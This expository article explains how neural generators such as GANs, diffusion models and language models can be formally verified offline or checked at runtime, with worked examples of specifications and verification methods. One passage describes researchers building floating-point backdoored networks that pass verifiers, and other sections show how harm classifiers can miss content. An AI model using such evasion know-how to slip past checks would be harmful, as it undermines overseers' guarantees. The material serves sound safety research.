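# Formal verification of neural generative models, compared with guarantees enforced at runtime

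## What does it mean to prove something about a generative model?

A generative model is a neural network trained to produce new data, such as pictures, text, or routes for a robot. It works by transforming random numbers, so the same prompt can give a different result on every run. Formal verification is the branch of computer science that uses mathematical proof, rather than testing, to establish facts about a program. For a model that plans robot routes, one might want to prove that no route it produces ever touches a wall. Offline verification proves, before deployment, that a fixed model meets such a requirement over a stated set of inputs. A runtime guarantee comes from checking or altering each output while the system is in use.

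Here, the generator means the trained network together with its sampling procedure. A specification states precisely which outputs, or which distributions of outputs, are acceptable. Engineers write specifications in forms ranging from simple inequalities to temporal logic. The safe set $S$ contains every output that satisfies the specification.

### Generators as functions of randomness

Mathematically, a generator is a deterministic function $G$ that turns a random vector $z$, the latent input, into an output $x = G(z)$. All the randomness comes from $z$, which usually follows a standard Gaussian distribution. *Certified Guidance for Planning with Deep Generative Models* (Giacomarra, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) uses this formulation for neural route planners. The satisfaction probability is the probability that $G(z)$ lies in $S$, the set of outputs that satisfy the required property.

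The simplest generators, such as generative adversarial networks (GANs) and variational autoencoders (VAEs), compute $G$ in one pass through the network. A GAN trains the generator against a second network that learns to tell real data from generated data. A VAE has an encoder that compresses data into a short vector and a decoder that reconstructs the data from that vector, but only the decoder runs at generation time.

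Diffusion and flow models, the usual choice for images, start from a full-size array of noise and clean it up in many small steps. In the notation of *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (2026), each step of a flow model is

$$x_{i+1} = x_i + (t_{i+1} - t_i)\, v_\theta(x_i; t_i, c),$$

where $v_\theta$ is the neural network, $t_i$ is a time that runs from 1 down to 0, and $c$ encodes the prompt. The function $G$ is therefore the same network applied over and over, and a proof about $G$ has to follow the computation through every application. Even a fast solver needs at least ten steps, according to *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025). There is a further complication. Flow models follow an ordinary differential equation, while diffusion models, as *Generative Models* (2026) explains, simulate a stochastic one, and that usually means fresh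 noise at each step. Giacomarra and colleagues switched the fresh noise off in their diffusion planner, so that the starting noise was the only random ingredient, and cut the sampler to six steps to keep verification feasible.

A language model has no single latent vector. It computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), draws one, appends it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole response $y_1, \dots, y_L$ to a prompt is the product of the probabilities along the way:

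$$\Pr(y_1,\dots,y_L \mid \text{prompt}) = \prod_{\ell=1}^{L} \Pr(y_\ell \mid \text{prompt}, y_1, \dots, y_{\ell-1}).$$

Anyone with access to a model's token probabilities can compute the exact probability of any particular response, but there are too many possible responses to do this for all of them. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{160}$ possible responses of only 32 tokens.

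### Why testing samples is not proof

Testing a generator on a sample of its outputs can miss rare failures. *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models*, by Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues, calls testing necessary but not sufficient, both for software in general and for machine learning. Suppose one output in 10,000 is unacceptable. A thousand test samples will all look fine with probability $0.9999^{1000}$, or about 90%. If the generator then produces a million outputs in service, about a hundred will be unacceptable on average.

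Real deployments make this arithmetic worse. Evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions a day (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*). Small changes in the sampling settings also matter. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) sampled one model on one prompt at two temperatures (the temperature controls how often unlikely tokens come up). They saw no harmful responses at 0.7 and four at 1.0.

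Training a model only on examples that meet a requirement does not guarantee that its outputs will meet it. Giacomarra and colleagues trained a GAN to plan routes around obstacles, using only example routes that avoided every obstacle and reached the goal. Only 11% of the routes it generated did both.

Samples do prove one thing. A single bad output refutes the claim that all outputs are good, with no statistics needed.

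### Sound and complete

A verifier is a program that takes a network and a specification and returns "holds", "fails" or "unknown". *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) calls a verification algorithm sound if it produces only valid proofs and genuine counterexamples, and complete if it always produces one or the other in finite time.

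Safety depends on soundness, which is easy to achieve on its own, since a program that always returns "unknown" is sound. Completeness is harder. Boetius and colleagues note that even computing a satisfaction probability under uniformly distributed inputs is #P-complete, which puts it among the hardest counting problems and makes it at least as hard as NP-complete problems. Most practical tools therefore give up completeness, at least within any realistic time limit, but network size still limits them. Dolcetti and colleagues report that the networks in the field's annual verification competition have between a few hundred and a few million parameters, compared with hundreds of billions for large language models.

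Usage of "complete" varies a little. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, call a verifier complete if it returns "true" for every true property. A search for bad inputs that reports success whenever it finds none is complete by this definition. It is also unsound, because it can miss bad inputs, so completeness tells us little about a verifier without soundness.

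A proof about a neural network as a mathematical function does not automatically hold for the network as it runs. Verifiers treat the network as a function on real numbers, but deployed networks use floating-point arithmetic, in which the order of operations can change the answer. In double precision, $2^{53} + 1 - 2^{53}$ gives 0, while $2^{53} - 2^{53} + 1$ gives 1. Szász and colleagues demonstrated the problem by building networks that behave correctly in real arithmetic but misbehave on particular hardware or software. None of the verifiers they tested detected the difference. These were deliberate backdoors, so they do not show that ordinary networks go wrong in this way. Checking a finished output largely avoids the problem, because the check examines what the machine actually produced.

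### Four forms of guarantee

The most demanding form says that every output from a stated input set is acceptable:

$$G(z) \in S \quad \text{for every } z \in Z_0.$$

*Robustness Certification of Generative Models* (2020) gives an example in which $G$ is an image decoder and $Z_0$ is a line segment in its latent space. The safe set contains the images in which a given classifier detects some attribute. A proof then covers the infinitely many images that $G$ generates from the segment. Verifiers usually obtain the proof by bound propagation, which passes ranges of values through the network layer by layer. The proof does not cover latent inputs outside $Z_0$.

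A weaker form tolerates some bad outputs but pins down how many. It places the satisfaction probability between two proved bounds:

$$L \le \Pr[G(z) \in S] \le U.$$

In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) compute such bounds for networks with Gaussian inputs. They cut the input space into boxes and try to prove each box entirely safe or entirely unsafe. The lower bound $L$ is the total probability of the safe boxes, and $U$ is 1 minus the total probability of the unsafe ones. The gap between $L$ and $U$ is the total probability of the undecided boxes, and cutting those boxes further shrinks it. For one aircraft collision-avoidance network, they took 47 seconds to prove that the probability of a safe output is between 0.9847 and 1. For another, they took more than six minutes and the interval was wider,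 0.9236 to 0.9999. These networks are controllers, but the mathematics is the same for generators, because in both cases the input is a random vector and the goal is to bound the probability that the output is safe.

For a language model, the pieces are responses instead of boxes. Suppose a search through the most likely responses finds acceptable ones with total probability 0.6 and unacceptable ones with total probability 0.1. The satisfaction probability must then lie between 0.6 and 0.9, whatever the unexplored responses contain.

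A statistical certificate gives up that certainty. Writing $p$ for the satisfaction probability, it has the form

$$\Pr[L \le p \le U] \ge 1 - \alpha.$$

Here $p$ is a fixed unknown number and the bounds are random, because they depend on which samples happened to come up. *Lumos* (2025) describes the usual recipe for language models: draw $N$ prompts independently from a distribution, count the $k$ acceptable results, and compute an interval from $N$ and $k$ by the Clopper–Pearson method, a classical formula for unknown proportions. When all $n$ samples are clean, the version that Nazeri and colleagues use bounds the failure probability by

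$$1 - (\alpha/2)^{1/n}.$$

If a thousand samples contain no failures, the failure rate is at most 0.37% with 95% confidence ($\alpha = 0.05$). Lowering that bound to one in a million takes about 3.7 million samples without a failure. *SAVER* (2024), a software toolbox, calculates in advance how many samples a desired probability requires.

Boetius and colleagues call such statistical methods "probably sound", and prefer bounds that hold with certainty for high-risk uses. Statistical methods treat the network as a black box, so its size hardly matters beyond the compute needed to run it. But up to one in twenty certificates issued at 95% confidence may be wrong, and the certificates don't show which ones. The methods also assume that the test samples come from the distribution that users will meet.

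The last form concerns a single output. An oracle $\Phi$, meaning a deterministic program that decides whether one finished output meets the specification, has examined this output and passed it:

$$\Phi(x) = 1 \quad \text{for this particular } x.$$

An oracle checks a model's output, as when a program compares a planned route with a map of the walls. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) mentions a more elaborate version, self-proving models, in which the model itself must prove to a fixed verifier that its answer is correct. In both cases, the guarantee covers only the output that was checked.

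### Proving in advance or checking each output

Statements about whole input sets or satisfaction probabilities describe the generator, so they can be established before anyone uses it, while a check on a single output has to wait until that output is generated. The simplest way to turn such checks into a runtime guarantee is rejection sampling, which draws an output, runs the oracle on it, releases it if it passes, and otherwise discards it and draws again.

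Rejection sampling requires no understanding of the network. Every released output satisfies the specification, as judged by the oracle, however bad the generator is. Rejection sampling also leaves the relative likelihood of acceptable outputs unchanged, because it only removes unacceptable ones.

A runtime filter that redraws until an output passes cannot guarantee that it will return one. If the satisfaction probability is $p$, the average number of draws per released output is $1/p$. Giacomarra and colleagues measured acceptance ratios for their untreated GAN planners of 0.08 in a U-shaped maze and 0.47 in a drone task, or about twelve and two draws per usable route, respectively. A system with a deadline has to cap the number of attempts. With $p = 0.08$ and a cap of 50, it fails to return an output about 1.5% of the time and needs a fallback for those cases.

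Discarding bad samples at runtime sometimes takes little time. Giacomarra and colleagues needed about 3 seconds on average to draw 200 good routes from a GAN. This fell to about half a second after they used a verifier to restrict the latent inputs to proved regions, but a single round of verification took about 2 minutes, and building the regions takes many rounds. At those speeds, the time saved makes up for even one round only after nearly 10,000 good routes. For the diffusion planner, a round took about 2 hours. Dolcetti and colleagues stress that verification doesn't have to be repeated until the model changes.

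Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) observe in *BEAVER* that when a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can remove the filters around it. A theorem about the weights still holds without those filters, which is a separate reason to want an offline guarantee.

### Gaussian latent inputs have no edge

Proving that every output is acceptable is the wrong goal for most image and trajectory generators. A Gaussian latent variable can take any value, however large. *Verification of deep probabilistic models* (Dvijotham, Garnelo and colleagues, 2018) notes that extreme latent values can produce garbage, so a requirement that covers all of them is likely to fail or to yield a vacuous bound, even for a model that almost never produces a bad output.

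The usual remedy is to prove the property on a bounded box and keep account of what lies outside. For $k$ independent standard Gaussian coordinates, the box from $-b$ to $b$ in every coordinate has probability

$$\left[\operatorname{erf}\!\left(b/\sqrt{2}\right)\right]^k,$$

where erf is the error function, a standard tabulated function. One coordinate stays within plus or minus 3 about 99.73% of the time, which sounds like nearly everything. Now take 24 coordinates, a realistic number, since Giacomarra and colleagues matched the latent dimension of their GANs to the route length and their maze routes had 24 steps. The box then holds $0.9973^{24}$, or about 93.7% of the probability. A flawless proof over that box leaves 6.3% of the outputs unaccounted for. In 512 dimensions the same box holds only about a quarter of the probability.

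Widening the 24-dimensional box to plus or minus 5 leaves out only about one draw in 70,000. But a wider box includes more unusual latent inputs, where the network may actually fail, and it loosens the ranges that a verifier computes.

There are several valid ways to account for the probability outside the box. Dvijotham and colleagues add it to their bound on failure, so a proof over the 24-dimensional box from -3 to 3 in each dimension shows that the property holds with probability at least 0.937. Li and colleagues start from a box holding more than 99.999% of the probability. Boetius and colleagues keep the unbounded space and split it at zero, then at 1, 2, 4 and so on, until the leftover regions carry too little probability to matter. Giacomarra and colleagues instead change the sampler to draw latent inputs only from boxes where a proof exists. Every output then complies, but the guarantee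 applies only to the modified generator, which may have lost much of the original's variety.

Language models have a similar problem. The function that turns a network's scores into token probabilities gives every token some positive probability, so an unrestricted model can in principle produce any string, including forbidden ones. Nazeri and colleagues remark that the probability of harm is rarely exactly zero even after careful training. Wadhwa and colleagues handle this much as one handles a Gaussian tail. They set a tolerance and leave responses with probabilities below it unresolved, and the combined probability of those responses widens the gap between the two proved bounds.

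## How can a requirement on pictures, plans or text be stated precisely?

Before a verifier or a filter can use a safe set, someone has to write it in a form that a program can check. A few lines of logic are enough to define a safe route for a robot, but there is often no direct way to define a safe picture or paragraph, so engineers use a second neural network in place of a definition.

### Inequalities on outputs

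The simplest specifications put limits on numbers. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark built around a conditional GAN, which has two networks. The generator takes a requested distance $c$ and random noise $z$ with four coordinates, and draws the view from a car's front camera with another vehicle at distance $c$. The discriminator uses the picture to estimate that vehicle's distance, $\hat d$. The verifier treats the two networks as one.

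The specification confines the inputs to small ranges and requires the estimate to fall in a slightly wider range around the same centre. With invented numbers, it might read:

$$0.48 \le c \le 0.52,\;\; -0.1 \le z_i \le 0.1 \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; 0.45 \le \hat d \le 0.55.$$

Competition files instead describe a counterexample, which is an input in the same ranges for which $\hat d < 0.45$ or $\hat d > 0.55$. If the verifier proves that no such input exists, the property holds.

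Some numerical requirements do not fit this form. Monotonicity, for example, requires that a larger input give a larger output, so checking it means comparing two runs of the same network. The competition's original file format, VNN-LIB 1.0, could not express such properties. It also lacked trigonometric functions, so a power-grid benchmark had the physics built into the network itself. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026) adds a formal grammar, types, and support for several networks and for their hidden layers.

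Even a simple inequality needs a rule for values that narrowly miss its bound. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that broke the constraints by a small tolerance. One tool could therefore prove a property while another gave a counterexample that was valid only within the tolerance, and both answers could count as correct. In 2026 the organisers required the input to satisfy its constraints exactly. They still gave full points if the output missed its constraints by at most $10^{-4}$, but such a counterexample could no longer overturn another tool's proof.

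A bigger weakness of the camera specification is that $\hat d$ is a neural network's estimate, even though the inequality is exact. If the discriminator estimates distances incorrectly, the vehicle can be in the wrong place even when the proof is valid.

### Temporal logic for trajectories

Requirements on a route usually involve time. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) presents signal temporal logic as a language for robot tasks. The logic starts from functions of the robot's state, each of which is non-negative when a given condition holds. It combines these conditions with "and" ($\wedge$), "not" ($\neg$) and operators for time. $\mathcal{G}_I$ means "at all times in the interval $I$", and $\mathcal{F}_I$ means "at some time in $I$". An "until" operator expresses requirements about order.

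Take the instruction "always stay clear of the wall and eventually reach the goal". Suppose the wall runs along the line $y=0$, "clear" means at least 0.5 metres away, and the goal is a disc of radius 1 metre around the point $(4,2)$. Writing $d$ for the distance to that point, the instruction for a route lasting four seconds becomes

$$\varphi = \mathcal{G}_{[0,4]}(y - 0.5 \ge 0)\;\wedge\;\mathcal{F}_{[0,4]}(1 - d \ge 0).$$

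Here is a short route with both functions evaluated at each point:

| Time | Position | $y-0.5$ | $1-d$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 2.0) | 1.5 | −3.00 |
| 1 | (1, 1.5) | 1.0 | −2.04 |
| 2 | (2, 0.8) | 0.3 | −1.33 |
| 3 | (3, 1.2) | 0.7 | −0.28 |
| 4 | (4, 1.5) | 1.0 | 0.50 |

The logic also gives the route a score, called its robustness. "Always" takes the minimum over time, "eventually" takes the maximum, and "and" takes the smaller of its two parts' scores. The wall part scores 0.3 and the goal part scores 0.5, so the whole formula scores $\min(0.3, 0.5) = 0.3$. The route passes, and its third point could move up to 0.3 metres towards the wall before the route failed.

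A positive score means the route satisfies the formula, and a negative score means it does not. *Temporal-Logical Stochastic Processes* (2026) points out that a score of zero does not show whether the formula is satisfied. For example, if $x_t = 5$, the condition $x_t \ge 5$ and its negation both score zero, although the condition holds and its negation fails.

Signal temporal logic describes continuous motion, but a generated route is usually a list of points. Two points on opposite sides of a thin wall can both be clear of it even if the path between them crosses it. If the robot travels in straight lines between points, one remedy is to require every point to be farther from the wall than half the longest step, because no position on a segment is farther than that from the segment's nearer end.

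The formula must also express the intended requirement. Tumova and colleagues give an example in linear temporal logic, a related language without numerical scores, in which a patrolling robot must, among other things, avoid an epoxy floor. Their formula ends with $\neg\mathcal{G}\,\text{epoxy}$, which strictly requires only that the robot be off the epoxy at least once. The requirement they describe in words is $\mathcal{G}\,\neg\text{epoxy}$, so a verifier given their formula would check the wrong requirement. Tumova and colleagues list several aids for writing formulas, including structured English, translation by language models and learning from examples of good and bad behaviour. Somebody should still check that the resulting formula means what they intended.

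### Grammars and rules for text and code

A grammar specifies which strings are well formed. The temporal formulas above have a simple one:

$$\varphi ::= p \;\mid\; \neg\varphi \;\mid\; (\varphi\wedge\varphi) \;\mid\; \mathcal{G}\varphi \;\mid\; \mathcal{F}\varphi,$$

where $p$ is any basic condition, such as "clear" or "goal". A parser for this grammar can check a language model that translates English into logic. It accepts $(\mathcal{G}\,\text{clear} \wedge \mathcal{F}\,\text{goal})$ and rejects $(\mathcal{G} \wedge \mathcal{F}\,\text{goal})$, in which the first operator has nothing to act on. It also accepts $\neg\mathcal{G}\,\text{epoxy}$. A grammar can guarantee the form of a text, but a well-formed text can still have the wrong meaning.

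For program code, static analysers go further by applying rules to the source without running it. One rule might forbid the C function `strcpy`, which copies text without checking that it fits in the space provided. The rule is precise, but it isn't equivalent to "this program is secure", because it accepts a hand-written loop with the same fault and rejects a harmless call that follows a length check. Better rules reduce both kinds of error without eliminating them. Wadhwa and colleagues note that security is undecidable in general, so no program can give the right answer for every piece of code. Anyone who wants a proof therefore has to choose a checkable property to stand in for security.

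### Generators as definitions of realistic input

A proof about a network that takes pictures as input has to state which pictures it covers. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) faced this problem in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, with a controller that uses a camera to steer a taxiing aircraft. To specify those pictures directly, they would have had to define every array of pixels that looks like a runway.

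The common substitute for a precise requirement is a small box of pixel changes around a known image. In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, Geng, Le and colleagues (2022) report that such boxes around the training images of handwritten digits covered none of the test images. They argue that writing a proper specification by hand on the input space is no easier than programming a solution to the task. Their alternative, which describes inputs by which neurons they activate, covered up to 84% of the test images.

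A generator offers another way. Engineers train $G$ to turn a description of a scene $s$, and perhaps a latent input $z$, into an image. They then attach it to the network $f$ that they want to verify and try to prove

$$f(G(s,z)) \text{ is acceptable for every } s \in C \text{ and } z \in Z_0.$$

The generator here is part of the specification, and $f$ is the thing under test.

In *Generate and Verify Semantically Meaningful Formal Analysis of Neural Network Perception Systems*, Serrano, Sylla and Warren (2020) applied this to a network that estimates a car's distance from a lane marking. Their generator drew 16-by-16-pixel images from two numbers, the true distance and the car's angle. They divided the range of these numbers into 400 cells and checked whether the estimate was always within 0.25 metres of the truth in each cell. The verifier proved this for 55% of the cells, found counterexamples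 in 14% and could not decide 32%. The run took 208 hours. They called the property "global correctness", relative to the generator, although all the training images came from one simulated lane with the camera's pitch and roll fixed.

Katz and colleagues verified a whole control loop. They proved that, for every 8-by-16-pixel image their generator could produce, the aircraft would stay on the runway from any position across its width if it started with a reasonably small heading error. If it started with a heading within 10 degrees of straight, it would settle near the centre within 16 seconds. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) builds on this approach, and its cases include an emergency braking system.

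Running a proof through a generator takes a lot of computation, and two later methods avoid it. *Auditing AI Models for Verified Deployment under Semantic Specifications* (Bharadhwaj, Huang and colleagues, 2021) introduced AuditAI, which trains a classifier and a generator to share one latent space. An encoder turns an image into a latent vector, and bound propagation starts from a box around that vector, so it does not pass through the pixels. The "verified error" is the share of test images without a proof of the correct answer. For a classifier that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays, it was 2% at a latent radius of 0.5, 12% at 1.0 and 43% at 2.0. On 100 classes of everyday images, it rose from 20% at the smallest radius tested to 94% at the largest.

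Hanspal and Lomuscio, in *Efficient Verification of Neural Networks against LVM-based Specifications* (2023), attached an invertible encoder partway through the network under test. The verifier runs the encoder backwards from a latent set to the network's internal features, then runs the rest of the network forwards to the answer. The researchers tested whether a network that labels the gender of faces keeps its answer as the pose changes along a line between two encoded images. With a large image decoder, the verifier proved none of 100 queries and left 58 undecided. With the invertible encoder, it settled all 100 in under three seconds each on average, and proved between 88 and 99 depending on where they attached the encoder. When every latent coordinate could vary at once, it proved fewer than 10% of queries, and only within a radius of 0.01.

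### Images the generator cannot make

These proofs cover only images that the generator can produce. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) argues that verifying a model on all the images it is meant for would require a specification of that whole population, which nobody has. One generator that Katz and colleagues trained drew the runway only between the dashes of its centre line, so a proof based on it would have left out most views that contain a dash. They used a better generator, but its training images came from a 200-metre stretch of one simulated runway, and they left other weather and times of day to future work.

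Katz and colleagues used a verifier to find the generated image closest to each training image. The share of training images that have a generated image within a chosen distance measures coverage, and this measure identified the faulty generator. It cannot detect kinds of image that are also missing from the training data.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested for the opposite error, a generator that produces unrealistic images, by showing people pairs of real and generated X-rays. Up to a latent radius of 1.0, people did little better than guessing, but at 4.0 and above they picked out the real image more than 70% of the time. Proofs at those larger radii therefore cover many unrealistic images, and Bharadhwaj and colleagues advise leaving such radii out of a model's published specification. They also suggest adding a runtime check to the offline proof: once the model is deployed, encode each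 new image and use the model only if the image's latent code falls inside the verified range.

That check also has limits, because a certificate for changes in the latent space may not hold for changes in the pixels. Bharadhwaj and colleagues changed the brightness of images directly, without the generator, and then tested 1,000 images that AuditAI had certified. They counted 96 as open to attack through small pixel changes, though the true number may be lower because their test can only rule attacks out. They regard this result as evidence of robustness.

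Hanspal and Lomuscio name three weaknesses of placing a generator in front of the network. The generator's encoder may capture the intended variation badly, its decoder may produce poor images, and the computation is slow. Their method addresses the last two weaknesses but not the first.

### Classifiers as judges of harm

A learned classifier can also define the safe set for a generator's outputs. If $h(x)$ is a toxicity score between 0 and 1, the specification might be

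$$S = \{x : h(x) < 0.5\}.$$

A threshold on a classifier's score makes a requirement as precise as any inequality. For example, a comment that scores 0.12 is acceptable and one that scores 0.81 is not. Wadhwa and colleagues accept such a classifier as an oracle.

The meaning of "harmful" is much less precise. *Jagged Judges* (2026) uses a plain-language toxicity policy for language models that act as judges. The policy covers coded language and seemingly neutral statements that marginalise a group. Under the policy, academic discussion, direct quotes for analysis and genuine questions are not inherently toxic. The same sentence can therefore be toxic in one setting and acceptable in another, and the words alone may not show which. Wadhwa and colleagues conclude that harmfulness has "no complete formal specification", and state their guarantees relative to the oracle they choose.

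A proof against a toxicity classifier is thus a proof about that classifier's verdicts. The gap is easy to write down:

$$\Pr[\text{harmful}] \le \Pr[\text{flagged}] + \Pr[\text{harmful and not flagged}].$$

Offline verification can bound the first term on the right, but bounding the second requires a definition of harm that is independent of the classifier. A runtime filter has the same problem. Suppose the classifier flags 1% of a model's outputs and misses harmful ones that make up another 0.5%. A filter that blocks everything flagged still releases the missed outputs, which make up $0.5/99$, or about 0.51%, of what users see. With either kind of guarantee, people have to read and label samples to estimate that figure.

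Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, tried to verify the classifiers themselves. They defined harm by example, passing 10,000 toxic texts through each classifier and drawing boxes around the resulting internal activations. They then computed the lowest score anywhere in each box. For all three classifiers, every arrangement of boxes contained a point that the classifier would let through.

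Those points are weaker evidence than they sound, because Kezins and colleagues could not turn them back into text, so some may correspond to no possible prompt. The boxes also define harm poorly. For the classifier built on the language model GPT-2, a single box also contained many benign texts, which the classifier should let through. For the one built on the larger Llama-3.1-8B, a single box contained only 23% of the toxic texts held back for testing.

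## How does a verifier prove a bound on every output of a network?

A verifier starts from the allowed inputs and works through the network, computing limits that no output can exceed. These limits are usually wider than the actual range of outputs, and the methods differ mainly in how much computation they use to tighten them.

A tiny generator with one latent input is enough to show the main methods. It computes

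$$G(z) = \mathrm{ReLU}(z+0.5) - \mathrm{ReLU}(z-0.5), \qquad -1 \le z \le 1,$$

where ReLU (rectified linear unit) keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into 0. Each ReLU, together with the sum it acts on, is a neuron. The specification is $G(z) \le 1.1$. A plot shows that it holds: $G$ is 0 up to $z=-0.5$, rises to 1 at $z=0.5$ and stays there. Nobody can plot a network with thousands of inputs, so a verifier has to reach the same conclusion by calculation.

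### Interval propagation

The cheapest method carries a lowest and a highest possible value through each operation.

| Quantity | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| $z+0.5$ | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| $z-0.5$ | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(z+0.5)$ | 0 | 1.5 |
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(z-0.5)$ | 0 | 0.5 |
| $G(z)$ | −0.5 | 1.5 |

The highest value of $G$ in the table, 1.5, is the highest value of the first neuron minus the lowest value of the second. It is a valid upper bound but too loose to prove the requirement, so the verifier has to return "unknown".

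The first neuron outputs 1.5 only when $z=1$, and the second outputs 0 only when $z \le 0.5$, so no single input produces both values. Interval propagation does not account for the two neurons receiving the same $z$.

### Linear relaxation

CROWN, a widely used method, keeps track of $z$ by bounding each neuron between two straight lines. A neuron whose input is never negative just passes it on, and one whose input is never positive outputs 0, so neither needs approximating. The difficulty comes from uncertain neurons, whose input can have either sign. If the input $a$ ranges from $l<0$ to $u>0$, then

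$$\alpha a \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(a) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(a-l)}{u-l} \qquad \text{for any } \alpha \text{ from 0 to 1.}$$

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. For the first neuron, $l=-0.5$ and $u=1.5$, so its output is at most $0.75z+0.75$. The second neuron is subtracted in $G$, so the verifier needs its lower line, $\alpha(z-0.5)$. Together they give

$$G(z) \le (0.75-\alpha)\,z + 0.75 + 0.5\alpha.$$

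With $\alpha=0$ or $\alpha=1$, the right-hand side can reach 1.5, which is no better than the interval bound. With $\alpha=0.75$, the terms in $z$ cancel and leave 1.125. Tools find good slopes by numerical optimisation. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2025 and 2026 verification competitions, optimises the slopes for all layers together on a graphics processor, as Ladner and colleagues describe.

The bound is still slightly too high, and no choice of slope can lower it. At $z=0.5$ the lines allow the first neuron to output 1.125 while the second outputs 0, whereas the real values are 1 and 0. A tighter relaxation has to constrain the two neurons jointly. Their inputs always differ by exactly 1, and a ReLU never increases the difference between two inputs, so the first output can exceed the second by at most 1. Adding that inequality lowers the bound to 1. An inequality added this way is called a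 cutting plane, and α,β-CROWN includes two methods for finding useful ones in large networks.

### Branch and bound

Another way to tighten the bound is to split the problem into cases. Suppose the verifier cuts the input range at $z=0$.

For $z$ between −1 and 0, the second neuron's input is negative, so it outputs 0. The first neuron's input is at most 0.5, so $G(z) \le 0.5$.

For $z$ between 0 and 1, the first neuron's input is always positive, so it outputs exactly $z+0.5$. The second is still uncertain, but the lower line with $\alpha=1$ gives

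$$G(z) \le (z+0.5)-(z-0.5) = 1.$$

Both bounds are below 1.1, so the proof is complete. Splitting also works with plain intervals, but more slowly. A verifier that halves every unresolved range needs ten pieces to prove the same requirement.

Branch and bound automates this process. The verifier keeps a list of unresolved cases, computes a bound for each, removes those it can prove, and splits the rest. It also searches for counterexamples and stops when it finds one or when the list is empty.

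A verifier can split on a neuron's sign instead of on an input. In the example, it could treat $z-0.5 \ge 0$ and $z-0.5 \le 0$ as separate cases. If it keeps the first neuron's old range of $[-0.5, 1.5]$, the bound is still 1.125 in both cases. If it first uses each case's condition to narrow that range, to $[1, 1.5]$ in one case and $[-0.5, 1]$ in the other, the bound is 1 in both.

Clip-and-Verify, a recent addition to α,β-CROWN, does this kind of narrowing. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) includes the developers' report that Clip-and-Verify cut running time by more than half on one family of problems about the stability of controlled systems.

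### Exact methods

Once a verifier has fixed the sign of every neuron's input, a ReLU network is a linear function, and a linear-programming solver can find its maximum. Exact methods use this to determine whether any given bound holds, given enough time. Dolcetti and colleagues explain that these methods write the network and the negation of the specification as one set of constraints, so any solution is a counterexample.

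Here the negated specification is $G(z) > 1.1$. Two neurons give four combinations of signs:

- Both inputs are negative, so $G(z)=0$.
- Only the first input is positive, so $z \le 0.5$ and $G(z)=z+0.5 \le 1$.
- Both inputs are positive, so $G(z)=1$.
- Only the second input is positive, which would require $z<-0.5$ and $z>0.5$ at once.

None of them allows a value above 1.1. (An input of exactly 0 fits either sign.)

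Mixed-integer programming expresses the same choice with a switch $\delta$ that is 0 or 1. For a neuron with input $a$ and output $y$, the constraints are

$$y \ge 0,\quad y \ge a,\quad y \le u\delta,\quad y \le a - l(1-\delta).$$

Setting $\delta=1$ forces $y=a$, and $\delta=0$ forces $y=0$. Letting $\delta$ take any value between 0 and 1 gives the linear relaxation, because the constraints then allow exactly the triangle between the ReLU and its upper line.

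Solvers do not have to try every combination. NeuralSAT, another competition tool, records why a case failed, using a technique borrowed from logic solvers. In the example, it could record that the first neuron cannot be off while the second is on. In a large network, one conflict like this between two neurons rules out a quarter of the combinations.

### Why exact verification is NP-complete

Deciding whether any allowed input makes a ReLU network break a specification is NP-complete, a result that Szász and colleagues credit to a 2017 paper by Guy Katz and others. A proposed counterexample is easy to check by running the network, but no algorithm can find one efficiently in every case unless P equals NP.

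The proof of hardness turns logic puzzles into networks. In the puzzle 3-SAT, each variable is true or false, each clause lists three alternatives, and the question is whether some assignment satisfies every clause. Writing true as 1 and false as 0, take the clause "$x_1$ or not $x_2$ or $x_3$". The neuron

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1 - x_3)$$

outputs 1 when the clause is false and 0 otherwise. If the network's first output is 1 minus the sum of all such neurons, it reaches 1 exactly when every clause holds.

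Network inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, which would make no sense as answers to the puzzle. Two more neurons per variable deal with this, because

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(2x-1)$$

is 0 at $x=0$ and $x=1$ and positive in between. The sum of these terms forms a second output, which the specification requires to be at most 0. A fast exact verifier would therefore be a fast solver for 3-SAT, and so for every problem in NP. One hidden layer is enough, so depth is not the source of the hardness.

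NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and particular problems can be much easier. The competition includes 100 networks built from random 3-SAT puzzles with up to 100 variables, half of which have solutions. In 2026 four tools settled all 100. Another tool, NNV, found all 50 solutions but could not prove any of the other 50 puzzles unsolvable, which requires ruling out every input rather than guessing one that works.

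### What makes a network expensive to verify

The number of uncertain neurons matters most for methods that split on neurons. With 50 of them there can be $2^{50}$, or about $10^{15}$, combinations of signs. Rewriting a network can add uncertain neurons without changing what it computes. If a neuron always outputs a number $t$ between 1 and 3, the expression

$$2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(t-2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(2-t)$$

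gives the same number using two uncertain neurons. A competition benchmark called Relusplitter makes networks harder to verify by destabilising neurons in this general way. Two tools still settled all 120 of its problems in 2026, while SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that never splits, settled 52.

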